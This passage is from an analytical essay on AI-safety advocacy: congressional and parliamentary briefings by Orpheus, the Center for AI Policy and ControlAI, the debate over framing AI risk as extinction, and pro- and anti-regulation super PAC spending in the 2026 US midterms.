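Orpheus thinks that many people overestimate how much of an "inside game" there is in Washington, and that for the most part nobody "has the ball". This is a little surprising, because later the same year Politico described a network with people all over the capital. He was a newcomer asking around, so he may not have heard about any quiet arrangements.

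He sent one short email to staffers who covered technology policy, naming his employer, describing the center's work in a line or two, and mentioning the comments he was preparing for the agency. The number of replies impressed him, and he doubts he would have got nearly as many on another subject.

Staffers who replied met Orpheus in the member's office or on Zoom. He first asked whether they had questions or would rather hear about his work, and they usually wanted him to start. He introduced himself and the center, said he focused on global security risks from advanced AI, and described some ideas for regulation. Partway through the trip, the center published a one-sentence statement in which scientists and the heads of leading AI companies said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Orpheus had helped draft the statement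 and cited it from then on.

Then he let each staffer ask questions. Some wanted to hear more about extinction. Others asked about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many asked whether he had draft legislation for the licensing system he was describing, and he didn't.

Everyone he met got a copy of the finished comments, and after especially good meetings he also wrote a personal follow-up. A minority of staffers kept in touch by sending questions, introducing colleagues or showing him what their office was drafting. Two introduced him to their member of Congress. He believes most of the trip's impact came from the staffers who kept in touch.

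If he did it again, he would bring a draft bill, because staffers take a visitor with a bill more seriously. He would also cut the comments, which ran to more than 20 pages, and carry business cards and a one-page summary from the first day.

Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, said he had shared a proposal for licensing advanced AI with about 40 Hill staffers, though they may not all have read it. His case fits both accounts of influence, because he was persuading staff already in place and worked for a think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded.

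Orpheus held 50 to 70 meetings in total. About 10 percent of offices told him that their member was very interested and might introduce a bill or take a central part in someone else's, which comes to five to seven offices if each meeting was with a different one. He counts about four staffers who both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill along, or roughly one for every 12 to 18 meetings. These figures rest on his own estimates, and he could judge how much a staffer cared only from how the staffer behaved in front of him.

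That is still a good return on cold emails. If the two-month trip cost as much per month as a Horizon fellow, whose base salary that year was $105,000, it cost $17,500, or a little over $4,000 per ally. The same rate across the offices of all 535 voting members would produce 30 to 45 allies. That estimate is probably too high, because staffers who answer an email about AI are more interested in the subject than those who delete it.

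### The Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings

The Center for AI Policy brought Congress its own model legislation, which would have required a licence for the most advanced AI, with evaluations by independent auditors. The bill also covered hardware security, legal liability, and emergency powers for the government. The center knew this was a lot to ask of Congress, so it also drafted smaller bills. Its plan for 2025 concentrated on whistleblower protection, cybersecurity, and planning for frontier models.

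In two years, its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers, about four a week. They also ran eight expert panels on Capitol Hill, on subjects including schools, cybersecurity and jobs, and published a report for each. More than 150 staffers came. At a separate demonstration day, research teams showed staffers some of the risks on live systems. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, attended and has since gone to other events on AI risk.

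In three cases, an office accepted the center's edits to a draft bill, and the changes included wider powers for a safety office and financial independence for safety officials. The center endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it by name in their press releases. One of the two congressional candidates it endorsed, Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, later wrote to AI companies' chief executives in language close to that of the center's candidate questionnaire. But a change to a draft matters only if the bill advances, and most bills don't. The center's former staff admit that they don't really know how much difference they made.

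The center closed in 2025 because it ran out of money, for several reasons. It hired too quickly and put some people in jobs that didn't suit them. Its staff never agreed on how best to do the work, and two of the founding team left early. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mostly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had supported it, but Open Philanthropy listed no public grant to it. Many funders feared that clumsy advocacy would make AI a partisan subject or lock in a bad law, so they set a higher bar for advocacy than for research. The center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, has criticized that preference at length.

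The closure weakens the persuasion account in two ways. First, the center had mostly built relationships, and many of them presumably lapsed when its staff found other jobs. Second, the donors with the most money evidently had more faith in research and placement than in meetings. They could have been wrong, but their preference makes it harder to credit meetings with whatever the whole field achieved before 2025.

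### ControlAI's method

ControlAI worked out its approach in Britain. García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians there between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, as she describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. They came in roughly equal shares from the House of Commons, the House of Lords, and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She first looked for politicians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, and cold emails worked better than she had expected. She followed up relentlessly and politely, and some people thanked her for it. At the end of a meeting she asked who else might want one. She recommends Orpheus's account to anyone who wants to do the same in Washington.

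Around 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for small tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" An advocate who tells these people that AI could kill everyone has to prove it on the spot, and García Martínez thinks she lacks the standing to do so.

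So she relies on other people's credibility. She hands the politician the Center for AI Safety's statement and lets them read the list of signatories, which includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some politicians remark on seeing Bill Gates's name. She then explains in plain words what worries these people, using a line or two that a politician can repeat to a constituent. One is that AI is "grown, not built." Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI system learns from data, and its makers can't readily see how it works.

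She also answers common objections. When politicians suspect chief executives of talking up their product, she points out that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks and that some employees were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in equity to do the same. One politician told her that a company's board would stop a dangerous system because that is a board's job. She suggests asking in response whether boards always prevent harm.

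She also compares AI with bridges, drugs and aircraft, whose makers have to demonstrate safety before the public can use them. But while engineers agree on how to test a bridge, there is no agreed test for whether a future AI system will escape control, so a duty to prove safety first could amount to a ban. ControlAI would be happy with that result, but a politician who accepts the comparison may not have noticed that it could lead to one.

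The meeting ends with a request to support ControlAI's campaign in public. People had warned the group that lawmakers would never back such strong wording, but by May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had publicly supported the campaign.

*Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (April 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence) describes how Miotti, Amadori and Alfour run ControlAI, which works rather like a sales operation. Each stage has a number that a recent graduate can work on raising. The first was the number of public supporters. They later added a harder one, the number of public statements lawmakers make about extinction from AI or preventing superintelligence after a ControlAI briefing. That number stood at 21 in Britain. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and ControlAI says this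 work led to several parliamentary hearings.

A public signature is much better evidence of persuasion than a pleasant meeting, but how much it shows depends on what the lawmakers signed. Supporters of the British statement acknowledge the experts' warning about extinction, agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. They do not ask for the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. Many of them also risked little by signing, since members of the Lords don't face voters, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have limited say over AI regulation.

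### What ControlAI has counted

ControlAI has published several totals for its briefings, which are easy to confuse because they use different units. The March figures below come from the group's chief executive, writing as Andrea (2026), and the latest figure comes from an undated page on ControlAI's American work that was online by June.

| Date | Place | Unit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
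| May 2025 | UK | Parliamentarians whom García Martínez briefed | Over 70 |
| March 2026 | All countries | Lawmakers briefed | 279 |
| March 2026 | US | Congressional offices briefed | Over 90 |
| April 2026 | US | Members of Congress briefed in person | 18 |
| April 2026 | US | Congressional offices briefed | Over 90 |
| By June 2026 | US | Members and staff together, since mid-2025 | Over 100 |

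The "over 100" in the last row includes both members of Congress and staff, and ControlAI uses the same figure for briefings on the same page. It may therefore add very little to the 90-odd offices of the spring. Those offices were about 17 percent of the 535 in Congress, and the 18 members were about 3 percent of the membership.

Miotti and colleagues say that ControlAI reached the 18 members and the 90 offices in five months with about one staff member, since a second joined only in the final month. ControlAI says its American briefings began in mid-2025, more than five months before the plan came out, so either the early months produced few meetings or the April totals leave some out. In both cases, one person visited about 18 offices a month, close to the rate at which the whole Center for AI Policy held meetings.

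ControlAI's success rate in Britain also rose, from one in three in May 2025 to about one in two by January 2026, when it had more than 110 supporters. The pitch may have improved, and politicians are more willing to sign when a hundred colleagues already have than when only ten have. Some politicians briefed early may also have taken months to decide.

The figures don't quite add up, though. By March, ControlAI had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany, which leaves fewer than 179 of its 279 for Britain and anywhere else. If half of those had signed, there would be fewer than 90 supporters, not 110. Either the rate was rather higher than one in two, or some supporters signed without a briefing.

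With $50 million a year, Miotti and colleagues would hire about 18 people to brief Congress, enough to meet every member within three to six months. They put the chance of winning an international ban on superintelligence at about 10 percent with that budget and about 30 percent with $500 million. When the plan appeared on the forum LessWrong as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a reader complained that it gave no reason to prefer 30 percent to 3 percent or 0.003 percent. The complaint is fair. ControlAI lists the hurdles it considered but says the probabilities are mostly gut feeling, and nothing it has counted so far helps much in predicting whether China would join a treaty.

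### Why visit an office rather than staff it

Briefings take little time and reach many offices, and an advocate whose meeting goes badly has lost only an afternoon. One ControlAI employee got into more than 90 congressional offices in five months, while Horizon has needed about four years to build up its 100 or so fellows and alumni, many of whom never worked in Congress.

Briefings are also more open than fellowships. A visitor may mistake a fellow for one of the senator's own staff, but an advocate who states their affiliation and asks for a ban on superintelligence is clearly an outsider. The staffer can discount what the advocate says and call someone who disagrees. If the office then acts, an elected member has decided to act after hearing from a known interest, which is how most people expect Congress to work. In Britain, ControlAI also asks lawmakers to support its position publicly.

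Persuading existing staff is only partly open, since the public can't see who visited them and donors pay for advocates as well as fellows. But at least Congress employs the person who writes the member's memo.

A fellow has far more time than an outside advocate, however. If the Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings lasted half an hour each, they came to 203 hours, or about five weeks of one fellow's work. A fellow can also be in the room when the office decides what goes in the bill, while an advocate has to hope that somebody remembers the meeting. Green-Lowe has estimated that the average staffer could spare 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. That estimate must be out of date by now, but when it was true, a single briefing could use up all of that time.

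The two methods may also have helped each other. A Horizon fellow working on AI would be likely to answer an email like Orpheus's, and the first fellows were in Washington that summer. Orpheus doesn't say whether any of his four allies were fellows. If any were, whoever paid their salaries should get some of the credit for those allies.

### Polite, busy and soon gone

Orpheus and García Martínez both caution that their own results are hard to judge, because staffers and politicians are polite as part of their job and don't tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time. Both advocates therefore look for responses that take some effort, such as an introduction, an offer to host an event or a look at a draft. Most of Orpheus's meetings produced nothing by that standard.

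Orpheus had expected the staffers he met to find talk of extinction ridiculous, but some told him they were already quite worried about something like Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. They were glad somebody was working on it, but had no plans to work on it themselves and didn't expect their member to either. A staffer with many priorities can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone and still spend the afternoon on a highway bill. Orpheus thinks he mostly moved AI a few places up staffers' list of priorities.

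Even that may not have lasted, because congressional staff turn over quickly and some of the four allies of 2023 have probably changed jobs at least once. They may have taken their concern to a committee or an agency, where it could have more influence, but advocates then have to persuade whoever replaced them. Because advocates need to keep coming back, briefings take a good deal more work than a single visit suggests.

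If a few good conversations can win an office over, opponents can reverse that with conversations of their own, and IBM can afford more of them than the Center for AI Policy could. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that the most advanced AI "freaked" him out, and he called for regulation. A year later he was co-chairing the House's AI task force and told Politico that he was unconvinced Congress needed to crack down. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired it, had spent months in conversation with IBM and its allies, and said that more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous. Politico's headline was *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*.

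ControlAI argues that extinction is an unusual issue because almost nobody wants it. It expects much less of the two-sided fight that makes campaigns over abortion or marijuana so expensive, and thinks lawmakers are held back mainly by ignorance. One commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* disagreed, citing the distinction between "mistake" and "conflict" theories of politics. Mistake theorists think people choose bad policies because they have misunderstood something, so explanation helps, while conflict theorists think people want different things.

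Lack of information explains only part of the disagreement over AI risk. Many staffers in 2023 didn't know what a large language model was. But IBM understood its own interests, and a senator who accepts that there is some risk of extinction may still disagree about how large it is, or fear that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. Besides giving briefings, ControlAI has helped some 30,000 people send more than 200,000 messages to their lawmakers. Miotti and colleagues say that a government will accept the downsides of a ban only when it is under pressure from many directions.

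The totals also overstate how many people briefings had reached by this autumn. In September, a departing Anthropic researcher's warning about AI spread widely online. Sam Silverman, who advises on technology and politics, said that this was the first time most politicians "have actually heard from a researcher", according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. He was probably exaggerating, but advocates had mostly been talking to staff. If Silverman is even roughly right, legislative assistants had seldom passed on to members what advocates had spent three years carefully explaining.

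### Whether to say "extinction"

Advocates disagree about what to say when they meet staff. Some would start with risks that people in Washington already understand, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or competition with China, and mention loss of control over AI later or not at all. Others would start by saying that superintelligence could kill everyone.

In 2023, Orpheus included loss of control and superintelligence in a longer list of threats but rarely made them his main point. He later thought he should have given them more weight. He has since written that the general message about AI and national security is less useful now that officials have accepted it, and that they now need a clear explanation of how an AI system might come to act against its makers' wishes. He also complains about the culture among AI-risk people in Washington, which he felt discouraged him and his peers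 from saying what they believed, though he grants that some of them would lose influence if they were completely frank.

ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes, but since the end of 2024 it has talked only about extinction from superintelligence. It treats time its staff spend on job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure. Miotti and colleagues argue that vague unease about AI leads to weak policy. A ban would be expensive, they say, so officials will look for half-measures, and only someone who understands that everyone could die will reject them. They also think caution looks insincere, because a politician who learns that an expert fears the end of humanity but signed only one statement about it, in 2023, will wonder why the expert isn't speaking out more.

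Honesty is another reason to speak bluntly about extinction. An advocate who fears extinction but talks about bioweapons because staffers are more receptive to that isn't being candid, and a staffer who finds out later will have reason to be annoyed. But bluntness doesn't guarantee accuracy. The headline on ControlAI's main public page, *Superintelligent AI*, is that top experts say AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The signatories of the 2023 statement said that the risk deserved priority alongside nuclear war, which doesn't mean that the two risks are equally large.

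Both camps can use Lieu's reason for changing his mind. He told Politico that it wasn't enough for people to say they were scared of frontier models, and that he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm". Advocates of focusing on familiar risks can name a specific threat, such as a pathogen, so that Lieu knows what to legislate against. ControlAI can argue that people had been too coy to tell him what the threat was. García Martínez, at least, spends most of a meeting explaining why everyone may die.

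The British results show that advocates can talk to politicians about extinction and get signatures, but not that this works better than leading with another risk, because ControlAI has not tried that on a comparable group. To test it, ControlAI could randomly assign half the offices on its list to an advocate who leads with extinction and half to one who leads with bioweapons, then count how many in each group take up a bill. Ninety offices would be too few. If about a tenth of them normally acted, that would be four or five in each group, and only a very large difference would stand out from chance.

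The best opening argument probably depends on what the advocate will ask for. A staffer can support testing for dangerous biological capabilities without having any opinion on superintelligence. For example, the bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar was preparing in September dealt with nuclear and biological threats that AI makes worse, and would have developers test their models with government experts. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said he hoped it would gain traction.

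A ban on superintelligence makes little sense to someone who doesn't accept the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that bills to ban it have been introduced in Britain and the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bills in September. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both American bills were still in committee in November. ControlAI doesn't name the 18 members of Congress it had briefed by April, so readers can't tell from its figures whether it persuaded any of the sponsors.

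## The case that briefings fail without voters and money

People who hold the third account of influence aren't surprised when a worried staffer does nothing. Members have far more worthy causes than they have time for, so they take up the ones where doing nothing would lose them votes, donors or allies. Even if a fellow drafts an excellent bill and an advocate explains it well, a senator can ignore it without consequences unless somebody outside the office imposes them.

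Jason Green-Lowe made this case in a series of posts in 2025, the year the Center for AI Policy, which he directed, ran out of money. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and he thought this was backwards. He argued that a field should put most of its people on its central task, and that this task was advocacy because the main obstacle was the incentives of AI developers. He thought people already understood those incentives well enough, but that changing them would take political effort.

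### Green-Lowe on incentives and on waiting

Green-Lowe argues that a chief executive who releases a model too early collects the profits, market share and glory but bears only a small part of the harm if the model causes deaths or a war or escapes control. He compares this with the incentives that once produced cars without seat belts. Lawsuits don't fix the problem, because most injured people never sue and most who do get little or nothing. OpenAI can therefore charge people for the benefits of ChatGPT but may never have to pay a bystander whom ChatGPT harms. He would make developers consult at least one other party before they deploy a billion-dollar model. That party could be an insurer, an auditor, a regulator, a company lawyer who worries about lawsuits, or a safety researcher with whistleblower protection.

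Some people in the field wanted a few more years of research before campaigning for anything. They doubted that anyone yet knew which policies would help, how to advocate for them, or where to find enough senior politicians to do it.

On the first doubt, Green-Lowe says delay does much more harm than an imperfect law would. He estimates that strict rules for frontier developers would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. Valuing a life at a conservative $1 million, he calculates that a law with a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths would be worth $1 trillion. He also says the industry's cost is less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the American AI market's revenue that year at about $41 billion, so the cost would be about 2.4 percent. The two revenue figures probably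 cover different companies, and both percentages are small.

His center's bill relied partly on thresholds of computing power, which he accepts could become useless as the technology changes. But the bill also set up an office to revise them, and he argues that a law obsolete by 2032 could still prevent a disaster in 2028. He isn't persuaded by Deborah Raji's worry that licensing would entrench the biggest firms, because a developer that can spend a billion dollars on computing can spend a million on an audit. He also doesn't think companies will move abroad, since most won't even move a hundred miles from Silicon Valley for cheaper rent. If a threat to leave became credible, he would soften the rule.

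He thinks more policy papers won't teach anyone how to advocate. Someone looking for a better political strategy would study particular senators, their donors and their chiefs of staff, which most AI governance researchers don't do.

Green-Lowe is not a neutral judge of how much money advocates deserve. His three-to-one ratio also depends on who counts as a researcher, since Jeff Alstott of RAND and Green-Lowe's staff did both research and advocacy. Still, even a two-to-one ratio would be odd if he is right about the obstacle.

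### The fight over state AI laws in 2025

A college student who has spoken to congressional staffers extends Green-Lowe's argument about companies' incentives to lawmakers. The student used to think an hour with a state senator would be enough to explain existential risk. But offices hear all day from people who can't pay the rent, want a pothole filled or believe in a conspiracy. Lawmakers protect their time by waiting until somebody they trust vouches for an issue, and then checking which backers and interest groups would object.

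The student's example is the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which came close to passing before the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Ted Cruz needed the support of Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican who had campaigned on children's safety online, so he offered her a five-year version with provisions meant to address her concerns. She was about to accept. Opponents then collected more than a hundred signatures from child-safety groups, and LawAI, a legal research organisation, quickly wrote an analysis showing that the compromise would not protect children as she had believed. Blackburn changed her mind, and the measure failed.

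This is good evidence that allies matter, but it gives little support for moving people out of research, since LawAI's lawyers could find the flaw in a few hours only because they already knew the subject. The signatures gave Blackburn a reason to care about the detailed wording, and she learned from the analysis what it meant. Blocking a bill is also much easier than passing one.

The student doesn't think voters are enough either. Even if 60 percent of them started talking about AI safety, the student wouldn't expect a law soon, because public opinion has so little influence on what Congress passes. This view is bleaker than most campaigners', and it implies that donors and organised allies matter more than voters.

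### Why some would rather stay quiet

The funders who preferred research and quiet expertise had good reason to fear a bad law. Congress rarely revisits most subjects, so a mistake in a statute can last for decades. A law that required the wrong safety test could reassure people without making them safer. Green-Lowe's trillion-dollar figure doesn't answer this concern, because he assumes the 0.1 percent reduction in the chance of catastrophe that produces it. If a bad law raised that chance by 0.1 percent, the same calculation would give a trillion-dollar loss.

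The funders' other fear was partisanship. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a case that should worry campaigners. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of almost 300 pages. It would have written the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, the industry would have got preemption of many state laws.

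Prominent AI-risk groups rejected the draft. ARI ran ads against Trahan that ignored the safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht, who liked the draft, admits it would probably have failed anyway. He worries about what other members learned from watching safety advocates run attack ads against a Democrat who had proposed a bipartisan safety deal.

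ARI and its allies were betting that a later deal would be better. The Democrats' victory in November has probably improved their chances of getting one, but they still need Republican votes, and what happened to Trahan may deter Republicans who might otherwise support a deal.

### Constituents and coalitions

Groups that accept the third account have tried to get members of Congress to hear about AI from their own voters. ControlAI's supporters have each sent their lawmakers about seven messages, so an office that counts messages may overestimate how many people sent them.

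Felix De Simone, who lobbied for PauseAI US, came to Washington from environmental campaigns in which volunteers and canvassers did most of the work. In Massachusetts and California, those campaigns also met with about 60 state legislators' offices, and both states passed the bills despite opposition from the fossil-fuel and pesticide industries. In his first months in Washington, he spoke to 16 congressional offices, many of which had not heard about loss of control before. His state victories fit the third account, but his early work for PauseAI US looked much more like ordinary briefing.

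Coalitions have done more than write letters. Child-safety groups helped defeat the ban on state laws. The American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors support the Guardrails Alliance, alongside employees of AI companies. Religious figures have also joined in. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence in October 2025.

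These allies changed the message. According to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli summary of Politico's reporting, campaigners turned an abstract fear of extinction into complaints about lost jobs, children's safety online and noisy data centres. Democrats ran 659 election advertisements that mentioned data centres this cycle, but none between 2020 and 2024.

Allies also limit what AI-risk groups can agree to. Leicht thinks the coalition is excellent at stopping things but its members share few goals, and that its child-safety groups, unions and populists would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow rules on frontier models. He fears that advocates for AI safety will end up acting "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat." An AI-risk group that joins forces with a teachers' union gains the union's members but also takes on its priorities, and stopping superintelligence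 probably isn't near the top of them.

### The money on each side

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake built up a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who favoured rules the industry disliked, and spent the rest on allies in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and preemption of state laws, spends through Think Big on Democrats and through American Mission on Republicans.

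Its main donors are Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman. In April, the group said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Not all of that money seems to have arrived. The network spent at least $54 million in the cycle, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had just over $20 million left. Greg Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI employees revolted.

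Public First is the main network on the other side. Brad Carson, who leads ARI, co-founded it. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, passes money to three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the network $1 million.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026 and $40 million in all, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). The headline of Birnbaum's article on the first gift, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, is a little misleading, because Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the money to influence federal elections. But such a condition has less effect than it may appear to, because if Anthropic's gift pays for the nonprofit's staff, polling and issue advertisements, other donors' money can go to the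 super PACs.

Those other donors are hard to trace. By the time Transformer published *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to its super PACs. This is legal, but awkward for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 openly, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard."

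Other committees on this side focus more on the power of technology companies than on extinction. Tomorrow Together, led by two Democratic operatives, and the Guardrails Alliance both aim to punish candidates they associate with the industry. Guardrails had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Curi also quotes Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community. He started giving to both parties' candidates after he saw early fundraising by the industry-funded Leading the Future, because he feared that a rich and ruthless committee would frighten politicians into silence.

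By the end of March, Anthropic employees had also made 302 donations directly to campaigns, worth more than $880,000, and OpenAI employees had made 162, worth more than $300,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The law limits the size of these donations, but a candidate can spend them on staff or rallies, while a super PAC has to guess what the campaign needs.

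Published totals for the cycle differ a good deal:

| What the total covers | Industry side | Pro-regulation side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent expenditures in Federal Election Commission filings to 6 November (Gage) | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| Each main network's spending on the midterms (NDTV Profit) | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by Public First's own count |
| Safety groups and individual donors by mid-October (Curi) | Not counted | $48 million |

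Gage takes the first row from Transformer's tracker of the filings. Independent expenditures are payments for messages that openly support or oppose a federal candidate. They don't include salaries, most issue advertising or spending on state races, such as the one for governor of Florida, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million. These exclusions probably explain most of the gap between the first two rows. In both rows, the side that wants more regulation spent more, which few people would have predicted when Leading the Future started.

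People dispute whether this was AI-risk money or industry money. Campaign Legal Center includes Anthropic's gifts in the more than $180 million that it says AI companies, executives and investors gave to influence this election, and it objects to all of that spending. The objection seems fair as a point about democracy, since Anthropic sells AI and will be subject to the rules it is paying to promote. But the two networks may still want different things.

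### What the money did in the races

The biggest contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, and Leading the Future decided to target him as a warning to others. The table shows the main AI spending in that race and four others.

| Race | Main AI money | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
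| New York's 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores came second | Stan |
| Valerie Foushee's Democratic primary, North Carolina | Public First: over $1.6 million for Foushee | Foushee won narrowly | NDTV Profit; Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* |
| South Carolina, Senate | Committees with links to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost | Stan |
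| Montana's 1st | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Aaron Flint, a Republican. Guardrails spent against him | Flint lost | Stan; Gage |
| Florida's 25th | Leading the Future: over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, in the primaries. Public First backed his Republican opponent | Moskowitz won | Miller and colleagues; Gage |

Both sides have tried to claim the New York race as a victory. Bores, whom Leading the Future campaigned against, lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and supports a moratorium on data centres. On election night Lasher told both companies' backers, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", according to Fortune (2026). In an article that Encode reproduced, Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores. WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) points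 out that the attack ads may even have helped Bores by making him better known in a crowded field. Polls in the spring didn't settle whether they had, since Public First's put him in the lead with 20 percent and Leading the Future's put him at 11, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

Over the whole cycle, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won (85 percent), against 10 of Public First's 17 (59 percent). These rates don't show that Leading the Future's money worked better, because each committee chose whom to back. If 48 candidates each start with an 85 percent chance, about 41 will win without any help. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* gives the example of Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann, two Texas Republicans endorsed by Trump. American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Steinmann, and both won their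 primaries outright in races that were never close. Public First's three Texas candidates all went to run-offs.

Public First's record is also hard to interpret. If a committee backed 17 candidates who each had an even chance of winning, ten or more would win nearly a third of the time by luck. Public First's results followed party lines, since its Democrats won in November while most of its Republicans lost. Measuring the effect of the money would require comparing each result with the candidate's odds before the money arrived. Even then, the committee might have picked likely winners using information that forecasters didn't have.

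The punishing committees have the most impressive record, but it may also be the most misleading. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, and so did all five of Guardrails' general-election targets. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so ten people lost in total, nine of them Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democratic incumbent, so a national swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat. Guardrails spent money opposing him and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. But this is one race, and other things may have hurt Gomez.

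The two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by autumn they were largely avoiding contested races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. His sources attributed this to the industry's growing unpopularity.

### Whether the money changed anyone's position

Fairshake's method works if other candidates see what happened to Bores and decide to say nothing about AI, so a committee using it doesn't need to win many races. Voters may barely notice, because many of the advertisements don't mention AI. One told Oregon Democrats that Val Hoyle stood up to drug companies (*'I got crushed'*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's network praised Ben McAdams of Utah for fighting "MAGA" and Gober for being a "MAGA warrior".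 These advertisements could hardly change what anyone thinks about AI, but they show politicians who has money to spend.

So far, Leading the Future's spending has won it little loyalty from the politicians it backed. After the group paid for his advertisements, Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, came out for state AI rules that its funders oppose. McAdams, one of its top beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. But Jimmy Panetta of California, who got nearly $600,000, stressed innovation and competitiveness after the election, which is close to the group's line, though he may have thought so already. Alex Jacquez of the progressive Groundwork Collective told Bloomberg that members now fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending.

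How much members of Congress should fear voters over AI depends on which survey they read. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) cites a New York Times/Siena survey in which the same subjects ranked 19th among issues. Both can be true, because a voter can consider AI a major factor and still rank many other issues above it. The exit poll gives members a strong reason to act on AI, but a member who believes the ranking can reasonably work on something else.

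Leading the Future's spending may still help it when a bill comes up. The group needs far fewer allies to block a law than Public First needs to pass one, and most of the candidates it supported are now in Congress. It says it will spend again in 2028.

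## Whether fellows and briefings change what an office does

Political scientists have measured how staff, information, donors and constituents affect what legislators do, but almost never on AI. Most of the effects they find are small or come from places quite unlike Congress. AI-risk groups have less evidence: a count of signatures in Britain and some figures on how many Horizon fellows find jobs and stay in policy.

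### Staff who move between offices

Placing fellows in congressional offices can work only if staff have some influence of their own. That influence is hard to establish because members hire people who agree with them, so an aide's views will match the member's votes even if the aide changes nothing. In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) partly addressed this problem by following aides who moved between members' offices. They used House employment records from 1993 to 2010 to find members who had employed the same aide within a few years of each other, then tested whether those members were more alike than their party, district, seniority and other characteristics would predict.

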